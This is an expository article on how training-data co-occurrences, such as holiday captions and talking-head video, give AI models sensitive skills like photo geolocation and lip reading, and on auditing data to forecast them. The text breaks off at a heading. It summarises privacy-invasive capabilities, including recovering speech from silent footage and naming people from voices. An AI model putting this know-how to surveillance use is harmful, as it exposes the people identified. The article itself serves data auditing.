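# Forecasting sensitive AI capabilities from incidental pairings in training data

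## What is an incidental pairing?

An incidental pairing is two kinds of information that occur together in a model's training data, although nobody put them together to teach a skill. For example, a travel blogger might post a photograph of the harbour, pastel houses and church tower in Piran, a small town on the Slovenian coast, with the caption "Our last evening in Piran". The blogger only wants friends to know where the family has been, but the caption also labels the photograph with its location. By training on enough pages like this, a model can learn to name a place from a picture alone, even when the photographer chose not to say where it was taken.

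Captions like this are common. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, sampled English captions from three large collections of web images and used a language model to identify any locations. Between 42% and 45% of the captions gave one. The sample included only captions containing one of 20 common words, such as "house", "beach" or "flag", so the figure for all web captions could be quite different. The share varied widely by subject. In one collection, Re-LAION, about 83% of captions with the word "hotel" gave a location, against 17% of those with "kitchen". Some places also had many more such captions than others. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions with a location, and all of Africa for 3.8%.

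People who assemble datasets can remove such answers. Google's Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images with captions, replaced names with general words, mainly because rare names made it harder to train a captioning system. Ilharco, Zhang and Baldridge (2019), in *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech*, print one caption before and after this change. In the original, Justin Timberlake performs at a named festival in Franklin, Tennessee; in the cleaned version, a "pop artist" performs at "the festival in a city". When Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) built a set of 12 million, described in *Conceptual 12M*, they kept place names and masked only people's names, this time for privacy, which changed about a quarter of the captions. The word "zanzibar", absent from the smaller set, appears 1,138 times in the larger one. So the team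 removed the answer to "who is this?" but kept the answer to "where is this?", although it was not trying to build a location-guesser.

### How a model learns without hand-made labels

A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as the word "cat" with a picture of a cat. In supervised learning, a model predicts the label, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that the essential part is having a target to check predictions against, and that a trivial transformation of raw data can often supply one without human annotation. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, relies on this because it uses broad data gathered mostly from the web, which is too much to label by hand. Two ways of getting targets from raw data matter most for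 incidental pairings.

One is to predict the next piece. A program cuts a text into short pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece given those before it. The piece that really comes next is the label. Written out, the probability of a whole text $x$ made of pieces $s_1,\dots,s_n$ is

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

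and training pushes this number up for real texts. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned in this way from some 8 million web documents. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, noticed that such documents contain what they called "naturally occurring demonstrations" of tasks. In one, a man named Burr complains about the word "perfume" and says he prefers the French, "parfum". A model that has picked up some French will predict the last word of that sentence better than one that has not.

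The other is contrastive training, which teaches a model to tell items that belong together from items that do not. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used it to train CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, another does the same for each text, and the procedure scores all $N\times N$ combinations by how closely the two lists match. It then adjusts both networks so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2-N$ false ones score low. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion false combinations. The team had first tried training a network to predict each caption word by word, but gave that up because it learned far more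 slowly.

Zero-shot use means having a model do a task with no examples of it in the prompt and no further training for it. ImageNet, for example, is a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. To test CLIP on it zero-shot, one puts each category name into a stock caption ("A photo of a ...") and picks the caption that scores highest against the image. CLIP got 76.2% right without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples, matching a well-known earlier network that had trained on them. With country names in place of the categories, the same procedure guesses where a photograph comes from. Radford and colleagues list geo-localization among the tasks that CLIP learned in pretraining.

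Researchers have never agreed on what to call this kind of learning. The CLIP paper cites four earlier projects that learned about images from accompanying text. Their creators called the methods unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, respectively. *Position* (2026), an essay on models of vision, objects to "unsupervised" because human supervision still enters through the choice of data and training objective. That seems right for the holiday photo, since its caption is a reliable human judgement about where the picture was taken, even though the person who wrote it had another purpose in mind.

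### Incidental supervision

In *Incidental Supervision*, the computer scientist Dan Roth (2017) argued that hand annotation would never scale to all the tasks people want machines to learn, partly because an expert may need five minutes to annotate a single example. He thought machines should learn instead from signals, often weak, that exist "independently of the tasks at hand" but correlate with them. Incidental supervision is the signal a model gets from an incidental pairing.

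*The Lean Data Scientist* (Shani, Zarecki and Shahaf, 2022) gives the example of inferring a person's gender from a first name without a list of names labelled by gender. Wikipedia has many biographies, and their opening paragraphs often contain "he" or "she". Counting these pronouns in the biographies of people called Andrea gives an estimate for that name (a mixed one, since Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in most other places). No editor chose a pronoun to teach anyone about first names. The signal is noisy and covers only people whom Wikipedia's editors thought worth an article, so it works best combined with other signals.

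Roth's example shows why one signal may not be enough. The task is to find how an English name is written in Russian. News outlets in both languages report the same events at about the same time, so mentions of "Hussein" rise and fall together in both languages, and a computer can match the names by timing. But mentions of "Iraq" rise and fall on much the same days. Timing alone cannot separate the two names, so the method also has to check whether the words sound alike.

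Roth distinguishes this from distant supervision, in which a rule labels a training set automatically. The standard example is *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (2009), in which Mintz, Bills and colleagues built a program to extract facts such as "this city is in that country" from sentences. Hand-labelled data for this kind of work contained about 17,000 examples, but they were able to take 1.8 million facts of 102 types from Freebase, a large public database. They treated any sentence mentioning two things that Freebase connects as evidence of how people express that connection. This rule works well for "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" but badly for a sentence about Henry's Edict of Nantes helping the Protestants of France, which mentions a city and its country without indicating where the city is. Good sentences outweighed bad ones enough for the program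 to extract 10,000 facts, about 68% of them correct.

The two ideas differ in their use of a labelled training set. Mintz and colleagues chose a task and wrote a rule to produce labels for it, which gave them a noisy but complete set. With incidental supervision, such a set may never exist. The border is soft in practice, since counting pronouns is not so far from a labelling rule, and it matters less than the fact that both approaches involve a person who knows what the task is. Roth writes that his approach "relies on the modeler to make use of incidental signals". Pretraining on web data involves no such person. The procedure rewards whatever improves the model's predictions, so a model can learn the link between harbours and town names without anyone having thought of it.

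### Three grades of intent

It therefore helps to sort pairings by their intended purpose. A pairing is *curated* when people matched an input with an answer to teach a model a task. ImageNet's labelled photographs are curated, and so are the 17,000 hand-labelled examples that Mintz and colleagues wanted to improve on.

A pairing is *exploited* when it arose for some other reason and researchers then used it deliberately. Television producers added recorded laughter to sitcoms for viewers. Shani and colleagues recount that two researchers later used the laughter as labels to train a program that detects jokes. The pronouns in Wikipedia biographies would belong here too, as does most of what Roth describes.

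That leaves the *unintended* pairing, which nobody arranged or meant to use for the skill in question. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018) contains an early case. It describes a model that writes Wikipedia articles from source documents. Articles about people from abroad often repeat the name in its original script, and the researchers saw in the model's output that it had learned to do this too. For example, it wrote the name Rohit Viswanath in Hindi. They called this "an unexpected side-effect". They ran no systematic test, but they found that the renderings were often correct and often absent from the real Wikipedia article, so copying does not explain them all. A year earlier, Roth had described a method built for nearly the same task.

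Exploited and unintended pairings are both incidental. Each grade applies to a pairing relative to a particular skill, not to a whole dataset, so one dataset can contain curated, exploited and unintended pairings. Shani and colleagues describe a series of studies that trained programs to tell men from women by the texture of the iris. Most reported accuracy above 80%, and one reached 99.5%, but most of the programs turned out to be detecting mascara. The pairing of eye photographs with gender was curated, but the pairing of mascara with gender was unintended.

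CLIP's captions are harder to classify. They are plainly exploited for recognising everyday objects, since the team collected them for that purpose. It is less clear whether they are unintended for recognising places, because the team searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, which included the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many popular Wikipedia articles are about cities and celebrities, so the search could have gathered captions that teach a model to name towns and faces even if nobody wanted such a model. Intent comes in degrees, and often the only evidence of it is what the makers of a dataset happened to write down.

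### What could anyone have known beforehand?

A sensitive capability is a skill that can expose people or cause serious harm, such as identifying a stranger or helping to make a weapon. Most of what models learn from incidental pairings is harmless. For example, the captions in Conceptual 12M also teach a model what a mangosteen looks like. But a model can learn sensitive skills from the same data by the same process.

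Before a company trains a model on the data it has collected, someone with access to the dataset could try to forecast the model's sensitive capabilities. The natural tool is a data audit, a systematic inspection of the dataset to find and measure the pairings in it. A forecast at this stage would be useful because the company could still mask or drop the pairings, as Changpinyo and colleagues did with people's names.

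Forecasting a skill from pairings looks easier in hindsight than it is, because once a model has shown the skill, one can search a few billion documents and find a pairing that accounts for almost any skill. A forecast has to be made before the skill appears, and it has to rule some skills out. In *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked on a narrower version of the problem, using a measure meant to show "ahead of learning" which signals would help with a given language task. But they started from a known task, and an auditor may not know which tasks to ask about.

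The GPT-2 team ran into the difficulty when their model translated some French into English, even though they had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training data. They gave it a few example pairs in the prompt, so this was not strictly zero-shot use. Radford and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them. They ran a language detector over the data to check their filter and found 10 megabytes of French in a 40-gigabyte collection. The French appeared in fragments inside English pages, sometimes right beside a translation, as in the remark about perfume.

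Anyone could have run that detector before training, but it is less clear what they would have concluded. Ten megabytes of French was about 500 times less than earlier researchers had typically used to teach translation without parallel texts, so a sensible auditor might well have predicted that GPT-2 would not learn to translate. That forecast would have been reasonable. On a standard scale of translation quality from 0 to 100, GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without parallel texts scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

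## Why does co-occurrence in data turn into a skill?

Training adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error, so a pairing can teach a skill if the skill would improve the model's predictions. Information theory gives a way to calculate the size of that improvement.

### What a pairing is worth in bits

When a model gives the right answer a probability of $q$, its error on that answer is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The error is 0 bits when $q = 1$, 1 bit when $q = 1/2$ and 2 bits when $q = 1/4$. The model's loss is its average error over all predictions.

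Let $Y$ be the country that a caption names, and suppose the model cannot see the photograph. It does best by giving each country the probability $p(y)$ with which captions really name it. Its average loss is then the entropy of $Y$:

$$H(Y)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}$$

Using any other probabilities $q(y)$ adds $\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ bits, which is never negative, so training cannot get below $H(Y)$ without more information.

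Now let the model see the photograph, $X$. It can use different probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ for each photograph, and its lowest possible loss falls to $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the country that remains once the photograph is known. The difference is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

If the pairing appears in only a fraction $p$ of predictions, the average saving is $p\times I(X;Y)$.

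Suppose there are 200 countries and captions name them all equally often. Without the photograph, the loss on the country's name is $\log_2 200$, about 7.6 bits. If the photograph narrows the choice to ten equally likely countries, the loss falls to $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, a reduction of $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. If one caption in 1,000 names a country, the average reduction is 0.0043 bits per caption.

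This saving is small, but the training procedure has no minimum size for an improvement to count. Over 400 million captions, the size of CLIP's training set, the saving adds up to about 1.7 million bits.

The real figure would differ for at least two reasons. Captions do not name countries equally often, as Basu and colleagues found, so there is less uncertainty for a photograph to remove. Other information available to the model may also help it predict the country. In a caption that ends "Piran, Slovenia", the photograph helps the model predict "Piran" but adds little to its prediction of "Slovenia" once "Piran" is in the context. If $Z$ stands for everything the model can already use, the photograph contributes $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, the information it adds to $Z$. This quantity is hard to estimate on real web data.

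### The same incentive in contrastive training

CLIP learned by matching captions to images rather than by predicting the captions' words. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) describes InfoNCE, the loss function used in this kind of training, and derives the score that an optimal model would give each pair.

Take a photograph $x$ and $N$ captions. One of them really belongs to the photograph, and the rest come from the dataset at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $y_i$ is the true one is

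$$\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x,y_j)},\qquad\text{where}\quad r(x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The ratio $r$ is how many times more often the photograph and the caption occur together than they would by chance. Training converts the network's scores into probabilities with the same formula, using $e^{\text{score}}$ in place of $r$. The two sets of probabilities match when the score is $\log r(x,y)$ plus a constant, which cancels out. *Clustering by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2021) derives the same optimum differently.

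In the country example, if a photograph narrows 200 countries to ten, a caption naming one of those ten is 20 times more likely than chance. The pair's ideal score is $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, the same as before. The two figures match because the average of $\log_2 r$ over true pairs equals $I(X;Y)$. Any factor that can be detected in both halves of a pair, such as a place, a speaker or a person's identity, makes true pairs easier to identify and is worth encoding.

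Contrastive training has a limit, however. Picking one item out of $N$ takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so the task cannot reward a model for learning more than that. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that images are likely to share more information than this. For CLIP, which used batches of 32,768 pairs, the limit is 15 bits. If the objects in a photograph are enough to identify its caption, the model gets no further reward for recognising the place. But a batch that large may well contain several harbours at sunset, and then the place could be the only detail that distinguishes their captions.

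### Does training really find the shared factor?

The formula for the ideal score does not specify what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Identifiability results address this by giving conditions under which training must recover the hidden factors that produced the data. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) proves such a result for pairs of different kinds of data, such as images and text.

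Daunhawer and colleagues assume that three kinds of hidden factors produce each pair. "Content" is identical on both sides, "style" may differ between them, and the remaining factors affect only one side, like background noise in a recording. Two separate processes turn these factors into the image and the text. They prove that if both networks reach the lowest possible contrastive loss, the networks' outputs contain all of the content and nothing else. They call this block-identifiability, because training recovers the content as a block without necessarily separating its parts. If the content were place and weather, the output would determine both, but it might not contain a single number that represents the place.

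The theorem assumes that the processes producing the image and the text are smooth and reversible, so that no information about the factors is lost. All the factors must vary continuously, every style factor must have some chance of changing, and the networks must output exactly as many numbers as there are content factors. The proof also uses the limit of infinitely many false pairs. Web data breaks most of these conditions. For example, countries and names are not continuous, and many captions do not mention the place, so place is not "content" in the theorem's sense.

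The experiments are more informative about such cases. In simulations that followed the assumptions closely, the learned representation predicted at least 95% of the variation in the content and none in the one-sided factors. The team then rendered scenes containing an object, such as a cow or a teapot, and generated a description of each scene. The text always matched the image on the object's shape and position, but only loosely on colour, because the colour words came from one of three randomly chosen palettes. The object's rotation and the background colour appeared only in the image.

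After training, the networks had encoded shape and position well and mostly discarded the facts that only the image contained. When their outputs had spare capacity, they encoded the colour too. They also kept some information that they should have dropped. A classifier could tell from the text network's output which of five phrasings a description used, with 48% to 80% accuracy, although the images contained no information about the phrasing. Daunhawer and colleagues attributed this to phrasing being a discrete factor.

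They conclude that contrastive training can encode any shared factor, even a noisy one, unless the output is too small to hold it. This conclusion matters more for web data than the theorem does, though the evidence for it comes from simulations and simple rendered scenes. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) has since extended the guarantee from two kinds of data to any number.

### Bridges

A model can also connect two kinds of data that never occur together in its training set if both occur with a third, which serves as a bridge. An early example is machine translation, where a system trained on several languages can sometimes translate between two of them without training on parallel texts for that pair.

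Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues at Meta (2023) tried this in *ImageBind* with six kinds of data: images (including video), text, sound, depth maps, heat images and motion-sensor readings. They paired each of the other five only with images. They took image and text networks that other researchers had already trained on billions of captioned images, and kept both fixed. They then trained a sound network contrastively to match a video clip's soundtrack to its frames. Frames showing a barking dog were already close to the word "dog" in the model's space of numbers, so the bark ended up close to the word too.

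One test of this link used recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sounds from a collection called ESC. ImageBind chose the correct written name 66.9% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. AudioCLIP, an earlier model trained on sounds paired with text, got 68.6%. Another test, using a collection called Clotho, required finding the recording that matched a written description. ImageBind ranked the right recording first 6.0% of the time, twice as often as a model trained on sound-text pairs gathered automatically.

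Direct pairing still did better on AudioSet, a test with 527 kinds of sound, where AudioCLIP scored 28.4 and ImageBind 17.6. However, AudioCLIP had used AudioSet's own labels in training. The best specialist system got 97% on ESC. ImageBind's videos also came from AudioSet, which people had labelled to cover many kinds of sound. ImageBind was trained without the labels, but the selection of videos may have made learning easier than it would be with ordinary web video.

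A bridge can pass on only what it shares with both sides. If sound and text are related only through the image, then

$$I(\text{sound};\text{text})\le\min\{I(\text{sound};\text{image}),\,I(\text{image};\text{text})\}$$

A picture can show a dog but not the pitch of its bark. The quality of the image network also matters. When Girdhar and colleagues used a larger one with the same design of sound network, accuracy on part of ESC rose from 56.7% to 60.3%.

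A data audit needs to count more than direct pairs, because a model can also link two kinds of data through a bridge, a third kind that is paired with both. ImageBind's training data contained no sound-text pairs, but the model learned to match sounds with text because both were paired with images. Sensitive capabilities could arise the same way. Interviews pair voices with faces, and news photographs pair faces with names, so a model trained on both could in principle learn to name a person from a voice.

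Later researchers have both built on ImageBind and moved away from bridges. *Any-to-3D Generation via Hybrid Diffusion Supervision* (2024) used ImageBind's networks to generate 3D objects from several kinds of input. In *EBind*, Broadbent, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead assembled direct matches: 6.7 million sets of five kinds of data put together by a program, a million sets of three kinds checked by people, and 3.4 million existing captioned items. Their model, with 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), outperformed models 4 to 17 times its size. Bridges can produce a skill that nobody supplied pairs for, but someone willing to curate pairs will probably get better results.

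### Why an incentive is not yet a skill

Mutual information measures what an ideal predictor could gain. A real model may gain much less, or nothing.

One reason co-occurrence may not turn into a skill is that the pattern is too hard to find. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a puzzle that illustrates this. The input is a string of 100 random zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether three particular positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. The string completely determines the answer, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit, the maximum possible. But any one or two positions give no information about the answer, so a learner has to find the correct three, out of 161,700 possible combinations, before it can do better than chance. Networks do learn such puzzles with enough training, but the mutual information alone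 can't be used to predict how much they will need.

The information may also be lost before it reaches the model. Processing $X$ cannot add information about $Y$, and many ways of processing it remove some. ImageBind reduced each two-second clip to two frames, enough to show a dog but far too few to follow a speaker's lips. Cropping can cut a street sign out of a photograph. Many phones save the coordinates in the photo file, and stripping this metadata removes a very precise location label.

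When Girdhar and colleagues cropped images and depth maps at different places, so that the two no longer lined up, accuracy at recognising scenes from depth fell from 26.7% to 16.0%. When they heavily distorted the video frames during training, accuracy on ESC fell from 56.7% to 22.6%. So an auditor needs to inspect the data as it reaches the model, after all the cropping and filtering.

A model can also learn an easier clue instead of the skill. The programs that seemed to tell men from women by the iris were mostly detecting mascara. Similarly, if most photographs of Slovenia in a dataset carried a tourist agency's logo, a model could learn to recognize the logo instead of the landscape. Once it uses the logo, $S$, the landscape adds only $I(X;Y\mid S)$ of information about the location, which may be close to zero for those photographs.

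Finally, a pairing may be too rare for a model to learn from. The threshold depends on how the model divides its limited capacity and training among everything it could learn.

### Which skills come first?

Michaud and colleagues proposed an answer, the quantization model. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills or facts, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The third assumption is that usefulness follows a power law, in which the $k$-th most useful quantum helps with a fraction of predictions

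$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. If each quantum saves the same number of bits whenever it applies, a model that has learned the first $n$ quanta has a remaining loss proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n}p_k\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

This is the reduction in loss from the country example, $p\times I(X;Y)$, added up over every skill that the model still lacks. It would explain why the average loss of large models falls smoothly and predictably as they grow, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. On this account, the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps.

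The theory also gives a minimum dataset size for learning a rare skill. Suppose that learning a quantum takes at least $\tau$ examples that use it. A dataset of $D$ examples contains about $D\times p_k$ of them, so a model can learn the quantum only if $D\times p_k\ge\tau$. If learning to name countries took 10,000 examples (an illustrative number) and one caption in 1,000 named a country, the dataset would need 10 million captions. Repeating captions would not make up for a smaller dataset, because repetition creates no new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes in its version of the theory.

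Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 versions of the three-position puzzle, some much more common than others. Networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. Each version went from unsolved to solved quite abruptly, while the average loss declined smoothly.

The evidence from language models was weaker. The team sorted 10,000 of a small model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, and checked whether the sizes of the groups followed the expected power law. The theory implied an exponent of about 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but also with many others. They also found that predictions of most words improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump. They called the assumption that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest".

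Later work gives some evidence for the jumps. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the error on individual tokens (words or parts of words) in real text across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The error on a token typically stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, then flattened again. When they repeated a run with a different random start, the drop came at about the same point. Models learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that depend on distant context later than those that depend on the last few words. But predicting one token in one place is not the same as having a skill, and may require several skills.

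Liu, Sun and colleagues (*What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026) tested skills more directly, with 91 simple tasks such as making a word plural or naming a country's capital. They recorded when each task first passed a fixed level of accuracy during training. The order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs (1 would mean an identical order). The orders agreed much less when they instead measured each model against its own best performance. Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts, as one would expect, but in the other 22 it emerged before at least one of them.

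Some of these models had trained on quite different mixtures of data, so a similar order suggests that frequency is not the only thing that matters. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to the theory. In their version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa}{p}$$

where $p$ is how often the skill is useful and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given what the model already knows. A model that can square a number, for instance, can get to the eighth power by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning the eighth power from scratch.

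A test of this used logic puzzles in which some answers could serve as steps towards others. Networks learned the simpler puzzles first when the harder ones that built on them appeared only 1.1 times as often, but when the harder puzzles appeared five times as often, networks learned most of those first, apparently by a direct shortcut. So the mixture of data can affect both when and how a model learns a skill.

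Other researchers doubt parts of this theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law but suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that useful features can build up inside a network well before its performance jumps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with a "Domino" model, in which networks trained with some common methods learn rare skills sooner than their frequency would suggest. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains the smooth curves without separate skills, attributing part of the loss to models packing more features into their internal numbers than will fit without interference.

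Michaud and colleagues suggested forecasting a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training data. If Minniti and colleagues are right, a forecaster would also need to know how difficult the skill is for a model that has already learned other things, which counting pairings does not show. The model's architecture also matters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more skills from the same amount of data with the same number of parameters. Two companies could therefore train on identical datasets and get models with different sensitive capabilities.

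## Did lip reading arise from ordinary video?

A video of someone talking pairs mouth movements with sound. The two match from moment to moment because the lips, jaw and tongue shape the sound. The web has an enormous amount of such footage in interviews, lectures and video blogs, and a model could predict it better by learning which movements go with which sounds. If the model could also turn the movements into words, that capability would be sensitive, because someone could use it to recover a private conversation from silent security footage.

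Lip reading therefore looks like a skill an auditor should predict from the data. Machines can now read lips, but it is much less clear that they learned to do so by accident from ordinary video.

### What the lips leave out

English has about 40 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. They produce only about 10 to 13 mouth shapes that an observer can tell apart (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition*). The sounds p, b and m all begin with closed lips, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" look nearly the same. People can also easily mistake "olive juice" for "I love you" (Uko, 2026, *AI lip-reading tech cuts ambiguity and misinterpretation*).

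Suppose for simplicity that all 40 phonemes are equally common and that they fall into 12 equally common mouth shapes. Identifying a phoneme takes $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3 bits, and the mouth shape supplies $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6 bits. The other 1.7 bits must come mostly from the surrounding words. *Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "I ordered a — for lunch", where the context rules out most words. Context helps much less with names and numbers, which may be what an eavesdropper wants.

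Researchers usually score a lip reader by its word error rate:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words the person said, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the lip reader got wrong, left out and added. An empty transcript scores 100%, and a transcript with many added words can score more than that.

### How lip readers came to need fewer transcripts

In 2016, Joon Son Chung and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to train a lip reader on BBC television footage, with transcripts of the speech as labels. Later teams used far more transcribed video, and by 2019 the best system had trained on 31,000 hours of it. Its word error rate was 33.6% on LRS3, a standard test made from TED and TEDx talks. Transcripts on that scale are expensive and hard to get for most of the world's languages.

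A network can need fewer labelled clips if it first learns from timing. Contrastive training can treat a clip of a mouth and its own sound as a true pair, and the same clip with sound from another moment as a false one. If both sounds come from the same video, the network can't use the speaker's voice to tell the pairs apart, so it has to learn how mouth shapes relate to speech sounds. In 2020, Chung and others used synchronisation-based training to prepare a network for recognising single words. Such a network still needs some labelled clips, because synchronised sound does not teach it to produce text.

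Another way is distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. In 2019, Triantafyllos Afouras and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on the soundtrack of untranscribed video and used the resulting text as labels to train a lip reader. With this method, people need to transcribe speech only to train the recogniser.

Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, built a system called AV-HuBERT that does most of its learning without a recogniser or any transcripts. The training goes as follows:

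1. A program measures the sound in each short frame of a video and sorts the frames into clusters of similar sounds. The cluster numbers serve as labels, although nobody has decided what any cluster means.
2. The program hides some stretches of the sound and replaces some stretches of the picture with footage from elsewhere in the same video. The network has to work out the cluster numbers of the affected frames from whatever it can still see and hear.
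3. For some clips, the program removes the sound or the picture altogether.
4. The program sorts the frames again, this time using the network's own internal numbers, which combine sound and picture. These clusters make better labels, and training starts another round. There are five rounds in all.
5. The researchers add a component that writes text, take away the sound, and train the network on transcribed clips.

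If $z_t$ is the cluster number of frame $t$, the first four steps minimise

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p_t(z_t)$$

over all frames in which the program has hidden the sound, the picture or both. This is the same kind of loss as in next-word prediction, with sound clusters in place of words.

Removing one stream entirely matters because, when only the picture is left, the network has to use the lips. Sound is much easier to use, and Shi and colleagues explain that without this step it would dominate the network's decisions, especially since the first set of labels comes from the sound alone.

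The first four steps used 1,759 hours of English video. With transcripts for 30 hours, AV-HuBERT had a word error rate of 32.5% on LRS3, slightly better than the system trained on 31,000 transcribed hours. With transcripts for 433 hours, its error rate was 28.6%. Distillation still helped, since adding a speech recogniser's transcripts of the remaining video lowered the error rate to 26.9%.

*Is Lip Region-of-Interest Sufficient for Lipreading?* (Zhang, Wan and Pan, 2022) gives an idea of how much the unlabelled pairing helped. A smaller version of the network, trained with 433 hours of transcripts, got 57.8% of words wrong when it learned from the transcripts alone and 40.3% when it had first gone through AV-HuBERT's unlabelled training. With the unlabelled training and only 30 hours of transcripts, it got 47.7% wrong, which was better than with 433 hours of transcripts alone. Sound accounts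 for a good part of the improvement, since Shi and colleagues got substantially worse results when they left sound out of the unlabelled stage.

Zhang and colleagues also showed the network the whole face instead of a crop around the mouth. With 433 hours of transcribed video, this cut the error rate from 40.3% to 33.8%. The neck and the sides of the face helped most, apart from the lips. The network also became better at telling speakers apart, so it was learning something about identity from the same footage.

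### An exploited pairing

The pairing of sound and lip movements in TED talks is incidental, because the speakers weren't trying to teach machines to read lips. But all of these teams exploited it on purpose. They chose footage of faces, usually cropped it around the mouth, and kept the picture aligned with the sound. Shi and colleagues also hid the sound so that their network had to use the picture. None of this is evidence that a model will learn to read lips when nobody is trying to teach it.

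The pairing still saved them a great deal of work, as one can see from devices with no such footage to learn from. Tacit is developing headphones that use radio signals to track the jaw, lips and tongue of someone silently mouthing words, according to *Oh Boy, Get Ready for Lip-Reading Wireless Headphones* (Pero, 2026). People do not post radio recordings of their mouths online. According to TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026), suitable training data "barely exists", so Tacit is building its own dataset from scratch.

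A model can learn a lot from a small curated dataset if the signal is good. *Silent speech with ultrasound* (Casecnikovs, Abdullin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads ultrasound video of the tongue. It was trained on 50 hours of data and reached a word error rate of 15.6%. The paper gives the best figure for lip reading as 12.5%, achieved with a million hours of data. The tongue leaves much less to guess than the lips do because it forms around 34 distinguishable classes of sound.

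### The state of the art in 2026

The table shows how error rates on LRS3 have changed, using figures from Yeo and colleagues and Shi and colleagues. Both 2022 rows are for AV-HuBERT.

| Year | Untranscribed video used first (hours) | Transcribed video (hours) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | 1,519 | 58.9% |
| 2019 | none | 31,000 | 33.6% |
| 2022 | 1,759 | 30 | 32.5% |
| 2022 | 1,759 | 433 | 28.6% |
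| 2023 | none | 3,448 | 19.1% |
| 2024 | none | 100,000 | 12.8% |
| 2026 | 3,305 | 433 | 19.4% |

Transcripts sometimes come from software rather than people. The 2023 system, Auto-AVSR, relied partly on text from speech recognisers, which is the distillation idea on a larger scale.

Yeo and colleagues obtained the 2026 result with a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in the words it is most confident about first. Most lip-reading systems write from left to right, so they must choose the first word before working out the later ones. For one clip, a strict left-to-right order produced "sage vision" as the subject of a sentence about political writing. The flexible order filled in the rest of the sentence first and produced "science fiction".

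Results are much worse on video other than TED talks. The same system had a word error rate of 39.9% on WildVSR, a test that uses video from other sources. Razlighi and colleagues tried three other specialised lip readers on ordinary footage of people talking and got rates between 47% and 59%. *AVSRBench* (2026) reports rates from 67% to 116% on GRID, a dataset of odd commands such as "lay blue with r 2 please". AV-HuBERT transcribed this example as "light blewer beer 3 song". Neighbouring words give little help in such sentences, so a lip reader has to depend on the video.

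### How much do they depend on the lips?

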